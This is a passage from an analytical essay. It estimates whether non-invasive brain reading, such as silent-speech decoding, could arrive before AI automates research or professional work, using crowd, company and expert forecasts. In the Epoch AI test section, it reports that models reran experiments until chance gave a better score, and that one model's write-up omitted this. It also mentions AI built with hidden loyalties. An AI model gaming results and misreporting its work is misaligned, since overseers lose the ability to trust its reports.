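All of these forecasts predate Brain2Qwerty v2, and none is about transcribing silent speech from outside the head. The telepathy question comes close, but its title doesn't rule out implants, and telepathy also requires delivering the thought to someone else. Manifold's question on reading human thoughts is closer in subject, but its unsettled criteria make the price hard to interpret.

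The 15% forecast for portable headsets is only weak evidence for or against reaching Level 3. The fMRI decoder that Tang and colleagues built inspired the question, but reaching Level 3 with a room-sized scanner like theirs would not meet the question's criteria. A simple command headset might meet them without reaching Level 3.

Two of the forecasts are hard to reconcile. Metaculus members gave Neuralink a 25% chance of selling to general consumers by August 2029, and interpolating between that date and the median gives about 32% by the end of 2030. RAND's forecasters gave a 6% chance that any company would get an implant approved for able-bodied people by the end of 2030. If anything, the RAND event should be more likely, since it isn't limited to Neuralink. Differences in the criteria may explain part of the gap. Still, the two crowds differ by a factor of five on a decision that a regulator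 will put in writing within a few years, so a crowd's estimate for telepathy in 2050 could easily be far off.

The forecasters also have little incentive to work hard on these questions. RAND's question was open for less than three weeks and never counted towards anyone's score. Metaculus won't settle the telepathy question until 2050. Only five people forecast mass use, so the median is roughly one person's guess, and a couple of new forecasters could move it by decades.

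### What experts have said

Experts have been more willing to give dates for implants. Works in Progress' *Brain-computer interfaces* (2025) reports that researchers, users and company founders expected the first US-approved devices to reach the market within five years, or by mid-2030. This is an impression from conversations, not a survey result, and the article doesn't give the number of people asked or the range of their answers. The forecast is compatible with RAND's 6% because the first approvals would almost certainly be for people with paralysis, while RAND's question requires approval for people without a severe injury or neurological disorder.

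Cvitkovic's estimate of 10 to 20 years for uses in AI safety is one of the few numerical estimates for non-invasive methods. Counted from 2022, that means 2032 to 2042. Cvitkovic assumes a concerted effort and argues for it in the same essay, so the estimate is closer to a case for investment than to a neutral prediction.

Foresight organisations often avoid probabilities. The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator, a Swiss foundation that asks scientists what to expect from their fields, sorts expected advances into 5-, 10- and 25-year horizons. These are useful for listing what might happen, but readers can't tell from them whether the forecasters think an advance is 30% or 90% likely. That difference matters a lot when comparing when brain reading and advanced AI will arrive.

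People who follow the industry have also been too optimistic. In 2020 the trade newsletter Neurotech Reports repeated an earlier prediction that non-invasive interfaces would soon enter consumer electronics "in a big way", while admitting that it risked being "twice-bitten". Six years later there are consumer products. *Brain-sensing headphones know when your focus starts to drift* (White, 2026) describes one of them, the Neurable One headphones, which use 12 EEG sensors to track focus and fatigue. These are general states rather than mental content.

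### Conduit's dates

The boldest forecast comes from Conduit, a San Francisco start-up that Rio Popper and Clem von Stengel founded in 2024 to build what it calls "telepathy at scale". *This Startup Will Pay You $50 to Let AI Read Your Mind* (Wright, 2026) reports that the company wants to sell a wearable that sends people's thoughts to AI assistants as commands.

Conduit's critics often quote one date, 2030. *Don't build mindreading* asks what the world will look like in that year, "when Conduit expects 'invasive general read'". The phrase comes from *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, a blog post by a new Conduit employee (Bashkansky, 2026) that describes three imagined scenes and calls them "optimistic but highly plausible".

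- **2027:** She wears a headband at work while looking at some plots. Every ten seconds Conduit's model turns her vague reactions into written instructions for an AI agent. She isn't deliberately saying words in her head.
- **2030:** AI companies train their models to accept Conduit's encoded brain signals directly, so that she can also send mental images. Conduit has started two new efforts, "invasive general read" and "general write", meaning implants that read more precisely and devices that put information into the brain.
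- **2035:** Her AI feels like another limb, and devices that write to the brain have made her own thinking faster.

The critic's version differs from the original in two ways. In the post, Conduit has only begun work on invasive reading by 2030. More importantly, that work uses implants, while the essay imagines officials putting on headbands. The headband appears in the post's 2027 scene, so Bashkansky's forecast for non-invasive reading is three years earlier than the date her critics quote. The forecast is also one employee's vision, written less than two weeks after she joined, rather than a schedule Conduit has committed to.

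Taken literally, the 2027 scene goes beyond Level 3. The headband picks up reactions the wearer hasn't put into words, which is closer to Level 4, and it does so while she makes coffee. But the scene could come partly true with a much weaker decoder. Bashkansky compares brain signals to a noisy GPS reading that becomes useful when combined with a map. The map is a language model that has information about what the user is working on. Given a badly labelled plot, such a model might suggest relabelling it without any brain data. A demonstration would therefore need the same control as the experiments on patient requests, a test of the language model alone.

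She is optimistic mainly because of a scaling trend. Conduit's model predicts an embedding of what a person wrote, and she reports that the similarity between the predicted and true embeddings rises linearly with the logarithm of the hours of data. Ynet's *Chess prodigy leaves OpenAI to build startup turning thoughts directly into text* quotes her saying the trend has "held for many doublings". She also says that sensors are getting better and cheaper, but doesn't describe Conduit's own. She places the field in its "GPT-2 era", a reference to the 2019 language model that wrote fluent but unreliable text.

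Tom's Hardware's *Basement AI lab captures 10,000 hours of brain scans* reports that Conduit recorded about 10,000 hours from thousands of people in six months, over 100 times as much as the typists supplied for Brain2Qwerty v2. Volunteers chat with an AI for two hours, by voice or keyboard, while wearing a four-pound helmet. The average is at most five hours per person, which makes the data well suited to testing whether a decoder works on someone new after a short session, the trend that matters most for Levels 1 to 3.

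The trend itself gives less support to the 2027 date. Conduit announced the 10,000 hours in December 2025. At the same pace, it would have about 50,000 by the end of 2027, or 2.3 more doublings. If each doubling helps equally, those would add less than a quarter of the gain Conduit got from going from 10 hours to 10,000. Repeating that whole gain would take ten million hours, and paying volunteers $50 per two-hour session would alone cost $250 million. Conduit could collect data faster or find a better sensor or training method, but then the forecast would depend on those improvements rather than the trend.

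Rising similarity also doesn't show how many sentences the decoder gets right. Bashkansky gives no word error rate and no score for the language model alone. Because volunteers are speaking or typing, the decoder may learn signals from muscles or movement planning, which would be weaker or absent in someone who is only thinking.

The blogger Nicholas Decker, who opposes the project, thinks it "probably won't actually work" because both people's thoughts and the measurements are noisy. Decker still expects steady improvement for as long as investors pay for it. This seems a fair reading of the evidence, but Decker gives no date, and the noise argument alone isn't enough to estimate one. Both camps also have reasons to skew their forecasts. Bashkansky estimates that Conduit could be worth over $1 trillion, and critics have a stronger case for stopping the work if it is about to succeed.

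### Other companies' targets

Sabi, a Silicon Valley start-up, has the nearest deadline. Its chief executive, Rahul Chhabra, has said that a beanie with EEG sensors will be available by the end of 2026, according to The Shortcut's *This start-up wants to make an AI beanie*. The beanie is supposed to turn internal speech into text at 30 words a minute. If the text were accurate, this would come close to Level 3, but EEG decoding got about two-thirds of characters wrong when people were physically typing. Sabi could ship on time with a beanie that doesn't produce accurate text at that speed, so an independent measurement of its error rate would be a better test than whether it meets the deadline.

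AlterEgo, a company that grew out of MIT, has shown a "near-telepathic" wearable that works silently. It detects faint muscle signals in the face and throat, not brain activity (Quittner, *'Near Telepathic' Wearable Lets You Communicate Silently With Devices*), so it isn't evidence about when brain reading will arrive. It may still turn out to be a better product than any brain scanner for people who want to send silent messages.

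Some companies give no date. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announces a stake in a laboratory with a "long-term mission" of bridging biological and artificial intelligence. The investment is evidence that money is entering the field, and perhaps that OpenAI expects results eventually, but the announcement contains no prediction that could later be proved wrong.

### The record of earlier predictions

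Claims to read minds are much older than these companies. Wright recounts that in 1908 Frederick Peterson, a professor of psychiatry at Columbia University, said he had built a "psychometer" that could read thoughts with a mirror and a lamp. The device was probably a mirror galvanometer, which shows a small electric current by moving a spot of light, though Wright suggests it may have been an illusion. Peterson had used a mirror galvanometer with Carl Jung to measure how the skin's electrical resistance changed when people heard emotional words. So the psychometer probably detected a real reaction, which Peterson mistakenly described as reading thoughts.

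Several recent predictions had dates or goals specific enough to check.

| Company | Prediction or goal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel, 2016 | Advance human intelligence, initially with implants | Had shelved implants by 2020 and turned to non-invasive helmets |
| Facebook, 2017 | Type 100 words a minute by non-invasive brain reading within a few years | Stopped work on the headset in 2021 |
| Openwater, 2017 | A hat that makes telepathy possible in about eight years | No such hat by 2025 |
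| Neuralink, 2019 | First implant in a person by the end of 2020 | First implant in January 2024 |

Facebook's attempt is the most informative because it had money, a clear target and a team of more than 60 people. Regina Dugan, who led the project, proposed using light to detect silent speech through the skull, picking up only words a person had already decided to share. When Facebook gave up the headset in July 2021, it said that a wristband reading muscle signals had a shorter path to market. Its parent company, Meta, began selling one in 2025. Facebook had also funded a team in San Francisco that decoded speech with electrodes surgically placed on the brain's surface. In 2021 that team reached about 15 words a minute from a vocabulary of 50 words, less than a sixth of the speed Facebook had been aiming for without surgery.

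Openwater's founder, Mary Lou Jepsen, planned to use infrared light to see inside the head in great detail, but the company has since moved towards medical devices, including one that measures blood flow to help detect strokes. Kernel also ended up measuring blood. Its founder, Bryan Johnson, put $100 million into it in 2016, and its laser-based method was still in operation in 2025, according to TBPN Digest's *Rob Toews on brain computer interfaces* (2025).

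Neuralink came closest to success. Musk set a target of about 17 months for the first implant, which took 54 months, roughly three times as long. Kernel also produced a working instrument, though not the one it first planned. Unlike these two companies, Facebook and Openwater had promised to read mental content from outside the head, and both missed their targets.

Two misses are a small sample, and famous failures are easier to find than modest predictions that came true. Today's companies also have advantages that Facebook lacked in 2017, including far better language models and evidence that decoders improve with more data. But the skull and the slow response of blood flow to brain activity still limit non-invasive recording.

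### How to discount a forecast

These forecasts can still inform an estimate if the forecaster adjusts for what each one predicts, who made it and how accurate similar forecasts have been.

1. Find the original wording, and check whether it describes the start of a project, a demonstration or a product in wide use.
2. Match the event to a level on the ladder. Set aside forecasts about muscle signals or general states such as focus.
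3. If the event isn't quite the level in question, estimate how likely that level would be if the event happened, and how likely it would be if the event didn't.
4. For a company's forecast, replace the stated confidence with the share of similar predictions that came true on time.
5. Correct for incentives only where they are stronger or weaker than in those earlier cases. The record of company predictions already includes the effect of wanting to impress investors, so a full second discount would count it twice.
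6. Give less weight to old forecasts and small groups.

The third step uses a standard formula, where E is the forecast event and L is the level:

P(L) = P(E) × P(L given E) + P(not E) × P(L given not E).

We can use the 60% forecast for telepathy before 2050 to estimate the chance of Level 3 by then. If we assume that Level 3 has a 60% chance if telepathy arrives, since telepathy might come through implants, and a 30% chance if it doesn't, the overall chance is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 48%. Counting only the case where telepathy arrives would give 36%, which is too low because someone could transcribe silent speech without achieving anything people would call telepathy.

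If Level 3 is equally likely to arrive in each remaining year, a 48% chance before 2050 means about 2.8% a year. That gives 3% by the end of 2027, 11% by 2030 and 23% by 2035, again counting to the end of each year. The early figures are probably too high, because nobody has yet shown that a sensor can pick up enough of silent speech.

The record for Conduit's 2027 scene is no successes in two attempts. Laplace's rule, a simple way to estimate a probability from few cases, adds one success and one failure to the record and gives a 1 in 4 chance of success. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a headband Conduit considered a success would also pass the Level 3 test, which allows no clues from the user's screen, and a 1% chance that someone reaches Level 3 by then if Conduit's headband fails. The total chance of reaching Level 3 by then is about 6%.

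That is twice the figure from the telepathy question, but only because Laplace's rule gives a high probability after so few attempts. With ten misses it would give 1 in 12, and the total would fall to under 3%. The conditional probabilities are also guesses. Conduit could make a better estimate possible by publishing its word error rate for silent speech in people outside its training data, along with the score its language model gets without any brain signal.

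## Choosing and dating the AI milestone

People disagree about which AI milestone brain reading has to arrive before. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists six events that an AI "timeline" can refer to, including AI taking over AI research, the moment when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and everyone's death. Two people who give dates ten years apart may therefore be dating different events rather than disagreeing.

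### Three milestones and what each one ends

The **research milestone** is AI that does most AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses a demanding version, the "Superhuman AI Researcher". It arrives roughly when a company would choose automated researchers with no humans over the world's best human researchers with no AI. A looser definition could give a much earlier date. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) cites Anthropic's report that its model Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research work, up from under 1% six months earlier. At that pace, AI would lead most of the work by early 2027, but the rest could still depend on people.

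The **professional milestone** is AI that beats strong professionals in nearly all non-physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines it as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

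The **checking milestone** is the point at which people can no longer check AI's work unaided. It will come at different times in different fields, and none of the forecasts below gives it a date. Checking is already slow in software. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a study in which AI agents wrote more code but companies didn't finish more software, because people couldn't review the code fast enough.

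Simple brain feedback stops being useful at the checking milestone, when raters can no longer spot the errors in AI work. A rater's brain produces an error signal only if the rater notices an error, so an EEG cap would then record the same approval for a flawed answer as for a sound one. Recordings of what people value could stay useful for longer, since people can judge an outcome without following the work behind it. But developers would probably need those recordings before the research milestone, because afterwards AI systems would be designing their own successors, perhaps too quickly for anyone to collect hundreds of hours of brain data.

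Neural lie detection has different deadlines for AI developers and political leaders. A company that wanted to give its AI a hidden loyalty today would need many researchers to keep quiet or fail to notice. With automated researchers, a handful of people could do it, so scans of developers need to be in place by the research milestone. For political leaders, the professional milestone matters more. Leaders depend on their staff, who could in principle demand a scan in return for their cooperation, but a leader who can replace the staff with AI can refuse to be scanned.

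These windows would probably close gradually. The professional milestone is the best one for the calculation because optimists and sceptics have both given dates for something close to it.

### What AI could do in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. If that continued, models would reach a working month (170 hours) around September 2027 and a working year (2,000 hours) around October 2028.

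The doubling time looks reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but that would shift the dates above by only about four months.

Matching a horizon to a milestone is much harder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead point out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knows what horizon would let a company do without human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would. METR's newer tests also include tasks that need judgement, and models do worse on those. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its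 staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

The research group Epoch AI tested the research milestone more directly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), it gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each, without internet access, and asked them to invent a better way of training language models. It then compared their methods with a recent human one that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Claude Fable 5's brought no real improvement. Newer models that had probably been trained on the human paper still didn't fully match its method.

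Both models had also rerun nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Sol's write-up left this out, and Fable 5's mentioned it only in passing. The researchers caught it, so people could still check this kind of work, but doing so meant going through every result. The test covered only one invention, and newer models have since replaced both models that had to invent from scratch. The test is good evidence that AI could not replace researchers in mid-2026, but weak evidence about 2028.

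The professional milestone hadn't arrived either. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and concluded that the models could not yet automate the organisation.

The strongest evidence for early dates comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR would not have been surprised by a true speedup of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the estimate.

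### What forecasters expect

That report changed several forecasts within days. Lifland and colleagues started from METR's doubling and its guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it, and calculated that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast (2 to the power 0.8). Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a less than 4% chance of such a speed-up by November 2026. They then estimated when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive, using several methods such as extrapolating Anthropic's automation levels. Most of the estimates fell between February 2027 and mid-2028.

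Most of the methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's reports about itself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. If Anthropic's true speed-up were 1.3, at the bottom of METR's range, AI's contribution in the same calculation would be a factor of only about 1.2.

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) features Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on that forecast, and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who expects a longer wait. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers another forecast of a short wait, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

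| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, without a slowdown |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
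| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Professional milestone | Median 2047, if it comes this century |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Professional milestone | Median 2050 (middle half 2039 to 2065), if it comes this century |

Superforecasters are people with excellent records on earlier forecasting questions. The last two rows assume that the milestone comes before 2100, which the median expert gave only an 80% chance. Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 80% gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall median is about 2057.

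### Why the dates are so far apart

Some of the spread comes from differing definitions. The panel forecast when most of its members would agree that AGI exists, which could be years after a laboratory builds it. Erdil's "full automation" may include physical work. The best-known Metaculus question on AGI also requires robotics, since the system must be able to assemble a model car, so its median isn't a forecast of the professional milestone.

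Different definitions can't explain the largest gap, though. The panel expects AI to beat the 90th-percentile professional decades after Lifland and colleagues expect it to beat top experts at virtually everything, which is harder.

Erdil traces the disagreement with Kokotajlo to a possible feedback loop in which better AI does better AI research, producing still better AI even with a fixed supply of computer chips. If each round of improvement makes the next one faster, AI could go from automating research to outperforming every expert within months. But the loop stalls if experiments need more computing power than companies have. Erdil gives a 10% to 20% chance that the loop produces large gains within three years, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

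Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes a position between them. A doubling of speed that came mostly from extra AI labour rules out the view that computing power already strictly limits progress, but computing power could still become the limit later. Davidson considers the METR report strong evidence that AI will automate AI research soon, but only moderate evidence that an explosion will follow. Full automation would make progress two to three times as fast even without an explosion.

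Forecasters also disagree about how far success on checkable tasks carries over to other work. Developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can mark the answers, as in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has sped up mainly in those two areas and notes that it may not have elsewhere. Patel accepts that AI has shown little ability to ask deep new questions, but thinks AI research hardly needs that ability, because a training method is valuable if it measurably works, even if no one can explain why.

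This argument is reasonable, but the Epoch AI experiment counts against it, because the models didn't invent anything comparable to the human method even though the task had a measurable score. However, models are starting to overcome an old weakness in learning from practice, which most jobs require people to do. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou tested models on ten playthroughs of a board game, and three of the newest were the first to improve substantially.

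Forecasters' track records favour the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18.

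The panel's short-term forecasts show the same bias. In April and May 2026, its median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and its median superforecaster said 2028. A model reached three hours while the survey was still open. At METR's current doubling rate, going from three hours to eight would take about five months.

But 18 months of software progress is narrow evidence for a forecast about every office job. People who follow AI closely also change their minds often. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and then earlier in early 2026. Mowshowitz, who thinks forecasters should have updated months ago, still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 slightly below 50%.

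### Three timelines for the calculation

Each column gives the chance that the professional milestone has arrived by the end of the year shown.

| By the end of | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 35% | 10% | 2% |
| 2028 | 50% | 20% | 3% |
| 2030 | 80% | 26% | 6% |
| 2035 | 90% | 39% | 14% |
| 2040 | 95% | 50% | 22% |
| 2050 | 98% | 66% | 40% |
| Median | 2028 | 2040 | 2057 |

The early timeline starts from the bottom of Lifland and colleagues' 35% to 65% range because they assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and somebody might. Patel gives no probability for "by 2030", so the 80% is a judgement, as are the later figures in that column.

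The middle timeline uses Erdil's two probabilities, 20% before 2029 and 50% by 2040. From 2029 on, it assumes a constant yearly chance of about 3.8% that the milestone arrives if it hasn't already. This timeline may place the milestone slightly too late if what Erdil calls full automation includes physical work.

The late timeline is the expert panel's forecast, including its 20% chance of no arrival this century. The panel gave no figures before 2039, so the early rows spread the first 20% of its probability evenly over the years from 2027. This timeline deserves the least weight of the three because the survey closed in May 2026, before METR's report on Anthropic, and because the panel has underestimated the speed of the one trend that is easy to check.

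The research and checking milestones would come sooner. Lifland and colleagues expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, about a year before the early timeline's median for professional work. In the middle and late timelines the feedback loop is weaker, so the gap should be longer. A five-year gap is a reasonable guess, and would put the median for automated AI research at about 2035 in the middle timeline and 2052 in the late one. For AI research itself, the checking milestone probably falls close to the research milestone, since people would struggle to review the output of a workforce that had replaced them.

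## Computing which comes first

Once both technologies have a range of dates, we can calculate how likely brain reading is to arrive first. If the median date is 2046 for Level 3 (transcribing silent speech) and 2040 for AI, brain reading would still have about a 40% chance of coming first.

### A formula for two waits

The simplest model gives each technology the same chance of arriving in every year until it arrives. A median wait of 20 years then means a chance of about 3.4% a year, and a median wait of 14 years means about 4.8%. If one of the two arrives this year, the odds that it is brain reading are 3.4 to 4.8, which is a probability of about 41%. The yearly chances never change, so the same odds apply whenever the first arrival happens. With median waits of m_N for brain reading (N for neurotechnology) and m_A for AI, the formula is

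P(brain reading first) = m_A / (m_A + m_N).

For Level 3, the 2.8% annual chance derived earlier from the telepathy forecast implies a median wait of about 24 years, so 20 years is a slightly optimistic round number. Other estimates are too vague to improve on it. *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) reports that a working group put high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces "more than 5 years" away, with no upper limit, and that one speaker, Juan Benet, expected transformative interfaces within three decades.

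Brain reading also has to be in use before AI arrives, so suppose the deployment lag is L years. The lag adds the same number of years whether it comes before or after the wait, so we can put it first. AI must then not arrive during those L years, which has a probability of 2^(−L/m_A), and after that the original odds apply:

P(brain reading in use first) = 2^(−L/m_A) × m_A / (m_A + m_N).

The table uses a 20-year wait for brain reading and a five-year lag, which is close to the six-year estimate for small-scale use. Waits start at the end of 2026.

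| AI median | Wait for AI | Level 3 demonstrated first | Level 3 in use first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 (early timeline) | 2 years | 9% | 2% |
| 2031 | 5 years | 20% | 10% |
| 2040 (middle timeline) | 14 years | 41% | 32% |
| 2047 (superforecasters, if it comes this century) | 21 years | 51% | 43% |
| 2057 (late timeline) | 31 years | 61% | 54% |

The lag removes the largest share of the probability when AI is close, about four-fifths in the first row compared with about a tenth in the last. Using a lag of six years instead of five lowers the probabilities in the three middle rows by only one or two percentage points.

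### Why early arrival is less likely than this

Assuming a constant yearly chance overstates the probability of arrival in the early years, because researchers must first solve several separate problems.

A model of a different technology shows how to handle this. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated when a computer might first run a working copy of a whole human brain. A Monte Carlo model draws random values for each uncertain quantity, works out the result, and repeats this many times to get a spread of results. Sandberg's model has four steps:

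1. Draw the level of detail the copy needs and a budget between $1 million and $1 billion. Use a randomly drawn curve for the price of computing to find the year when that budget buys enough computing power.
2. Draw a year within the next 30 when serious work on scanning begins, then a development time averaging about ten years.
3. From the same starting year, draw the time neuroscientists need to turn a scan into a model that runs. This has a much wider spread, because nobody knows how hard the problem is.
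4. Take the latest of the three dates.

Over 100,000 runs, the median date was 2064, half fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% came before 2040. These figures leave out the 20% of runs in which computers never became powerful enough. Computing was the last piece to arrive in 56% of the successful runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

The results depend heavily on the assumed price curve. A post on the blog Overcoming Bias objected that an earlier version assumed computing costs would soon reach a permanent floor. When Sandberg tried a curve with no floor, the median moved 51 years later, to 2115, because that curve also followed the slower long-run trend in computing. Sandberg writes that such alternatives don't drastically change the conclusions, but this shift is nearly twice the width of the range containing the middle half of the original results. Sandberg also admits that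 the model is in many ways just a combination of its author's guesses.

The dates don't apply to Level 3, which needs neither a complete scan nor a simulated brain, but the fourth step is still useful. Level 3 needs at least three things: a sensor outside the head that picks up enough of silent speech, a way to train a decoder on thoughts whose timing nobody can record, and a decoder that works on a new person after two hours of calibration. Suppose each has a constant yearly chance of arriving and a median wait of about nine years. Each then has a 27% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, but the chance that all three arrive by then is 0.27³, or 2%. That chance rises to 13% by 2035 and 50% by 2046.

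This three-part model has the same 20-year median as the constant model, which gives 13% by 2030 and 27% by 2035. If one discovery could solve two of the problems, the right forecast would fall somewhere between the two models. The three-part model seems closer to right for now, because nobody has clearly solved any of the three problems.

### Results for the three AI timelines

The AI timelines don't follow constant yearly chances either. The early one puts 80% of its probability before the end of 2030 and spreads the rest over decades. To calculate the chance that brain reading comes first from the full timelines, we multiply the chance that AI arrives in each period by the chance that brain reading has arrived by then, and add up the results. For example, the middle timeline gives AI an 11% chance of arriving between 2036 and 2040. If it does, Level 3 has on average a 33% chance of having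 arrived already under the constant model, so this period adds 3.6 percentage points to the chance that Level 3 comes first.

| AI timeline | Demonstrated first, constant model | Demonstrated first, three-part model | In use first, constant model | In use first, three-part model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 11% | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| Middle | 41% | 40% | 34% | 33% |
| Late | 62% | 65% | 55% | 58% |

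The late timeline includes a 20% chance that AI doesn't arrive this century. In that case, these figures count brain reading as first only if it arrives by 2100.

The choice of model matters mainly in the early timeline, where the three-part model halves the chance of an early demonstration. In the other two timelines, the model's higher chances later roughly offset its lower chances at the start.

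A forecaster has to weight the timelines to get a single probability for each outcome. Weights of 40% for the early timeline, 40% for the middle one and 20% for the late one would reflect the weaker evidence for late dates. With these weights, Level 3 has about a one in three chance of being demonstrated before the professional milestone and about a one in four chance of being in use by then. Someone who trusts the recent forecasts from people close to the AI companies should make both probabilities much lower.

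The odds are also worse for any use that has to be ready by the research milestone, when AI does most AI research. The median estimates for reaching that milestone are roughly 1, 9 and 26 years away, and the simple formula gives Level 3 a 5%, 31% and 57% chance, respectively, of being demonstrated first. With the five-year lag, the chance that Level 3 is in use by then falls to under 1%, to 21% and to 49%.

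Other levels need their own inputs. Level 1, detecting a cooperative person's reaction, might have a median wait of three years and a lag of two. Level 5, detecting a hidden belief in someone who resists, might have a median wait of 40 years and a lag of 20. The lags are based on the histories of earlier technologies, but the waits are guesses. In the three timelines, the simple formula gives Level 1 a 20%, 75% or 87% chance of being in use before the professional milestone. For Level 5, the chances are under 1%, 10% and 28%.

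### AI help before the milestone

The two dates aren't independent, although the calculation so far has treated them as if they were. Language models are already part of the best decoders, and AI agents can write analysis code and search for better training methods. If AI doubled the pace of brain-reading research from now on, the median wait would fall from 20 years to 10. With a five-year median for AI, the chance that Level 3 is in use first would rise from 10% to 17%. With a two-year median, it would rise only from 2% to 3%, because the faster research would have so little time to produce results.

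AI might also help less than that, because better software can't overcome the limits of the sensors or shorten the time it takes to record volunteers.

Fast AI progress would bring brain reading forward, but slow AI progress would mean less help for brain research, so a link between the two dates does not necessarily improve the odds that brain reading comes first. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In the fast one, the median waits are 5 years for AI and 10 for brain reading, and in the slow one they are 21 and 30. If brain reading takes another five years to come into use after it arrives, it is in use before AI arrives 17% of the time in the fast world and 35% in the slow one, an average of 26%.

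If the waits were unrelated, all four combinations would be equally likely and the average would be 29%. Most of the difference comes from the combination of late AI and early brain reading, in which brain reading is in use first 57% of the time. A link between the dates makes that combination rarer. The effect is small here, but a forecaster who expects AI to speed up brain research should also be more pessimistic about it if AI stalls.

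### AI help after the milestone

The larger speed-up would come once AI could do most of the research itself. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei predicts that powerful AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years, and he applies the same estimate to neuroscience. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic and used to build probes for recording small groups of neurons.

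The argument starts from the claim that a few discoveries drive most of the progress in biology, perhaps one major one a year, and that many of them are new ways to measure or alter living things. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come much earlier. Biologists knew in the 1980s about the bacterial system behind CRISPR gene editing, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes in general. Millions of AI researchers, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner, might therefore make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

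The speed-up begins only when AI arrives, so it doesn't change the odds of brain reading coming first, only how far behind AI it would be if it came second. If AI arrived in 2040 with Level 3 still 20 years away, progress at ten times the speed would bring the demonstration in 2042 instead of 2060. Use would follow in about 2047 if the lag stayed at five years.

Amodei also sets out the main objections:

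- **Experiments:** people and animals don't respond faster because the researcher is cleverer, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Hardware:** engineers have to design, build and test instruments several times over.
- **Data:** extra intelligence is of limited use when the measurements needed to choose between theories don't exist.
- **Rules and habits:** clinical trials, laws and people's reluctance to change all take time.
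- **Physical limits:** no amount of intelligence gets round a law of physics.

For these reasons Amodei is very sceptical that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one. A short calculation shows how much the delays could matter. If AI speeds up a share f of the remaining work tenfold and leaves the rest unchanged, a 20-year wait becomes

20 × (f/10 + 1 − f) years.

The wait is still 11 years if AI can speed up only half of the work, and 3.8 years if it can speed up 90%. It gets close to two years only if AI accelerates nearly everything, including the experiments. Amodei replies that AI would direct laboratories and invent new methods as well as analyse data, and that many experiments could run in parallel.

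Brain reading seems to fit this reply fairly well. A recording session takes hours, whereas a trial of an anti-ageing drug could take decades, and a hundred scanners can collect data at once. New sensors would take longer to develop, though. The limits of neuroscience may be another obstacle, since theories of how neural circuits work cover only a few areas of the brain, according to the Stanford review quoted in The Sociable's *Dystopian mind-reading, brain control tech is not imminent* (2026). A decoder can work without such a theory, but choosing which new sensor to build would be harder without one.

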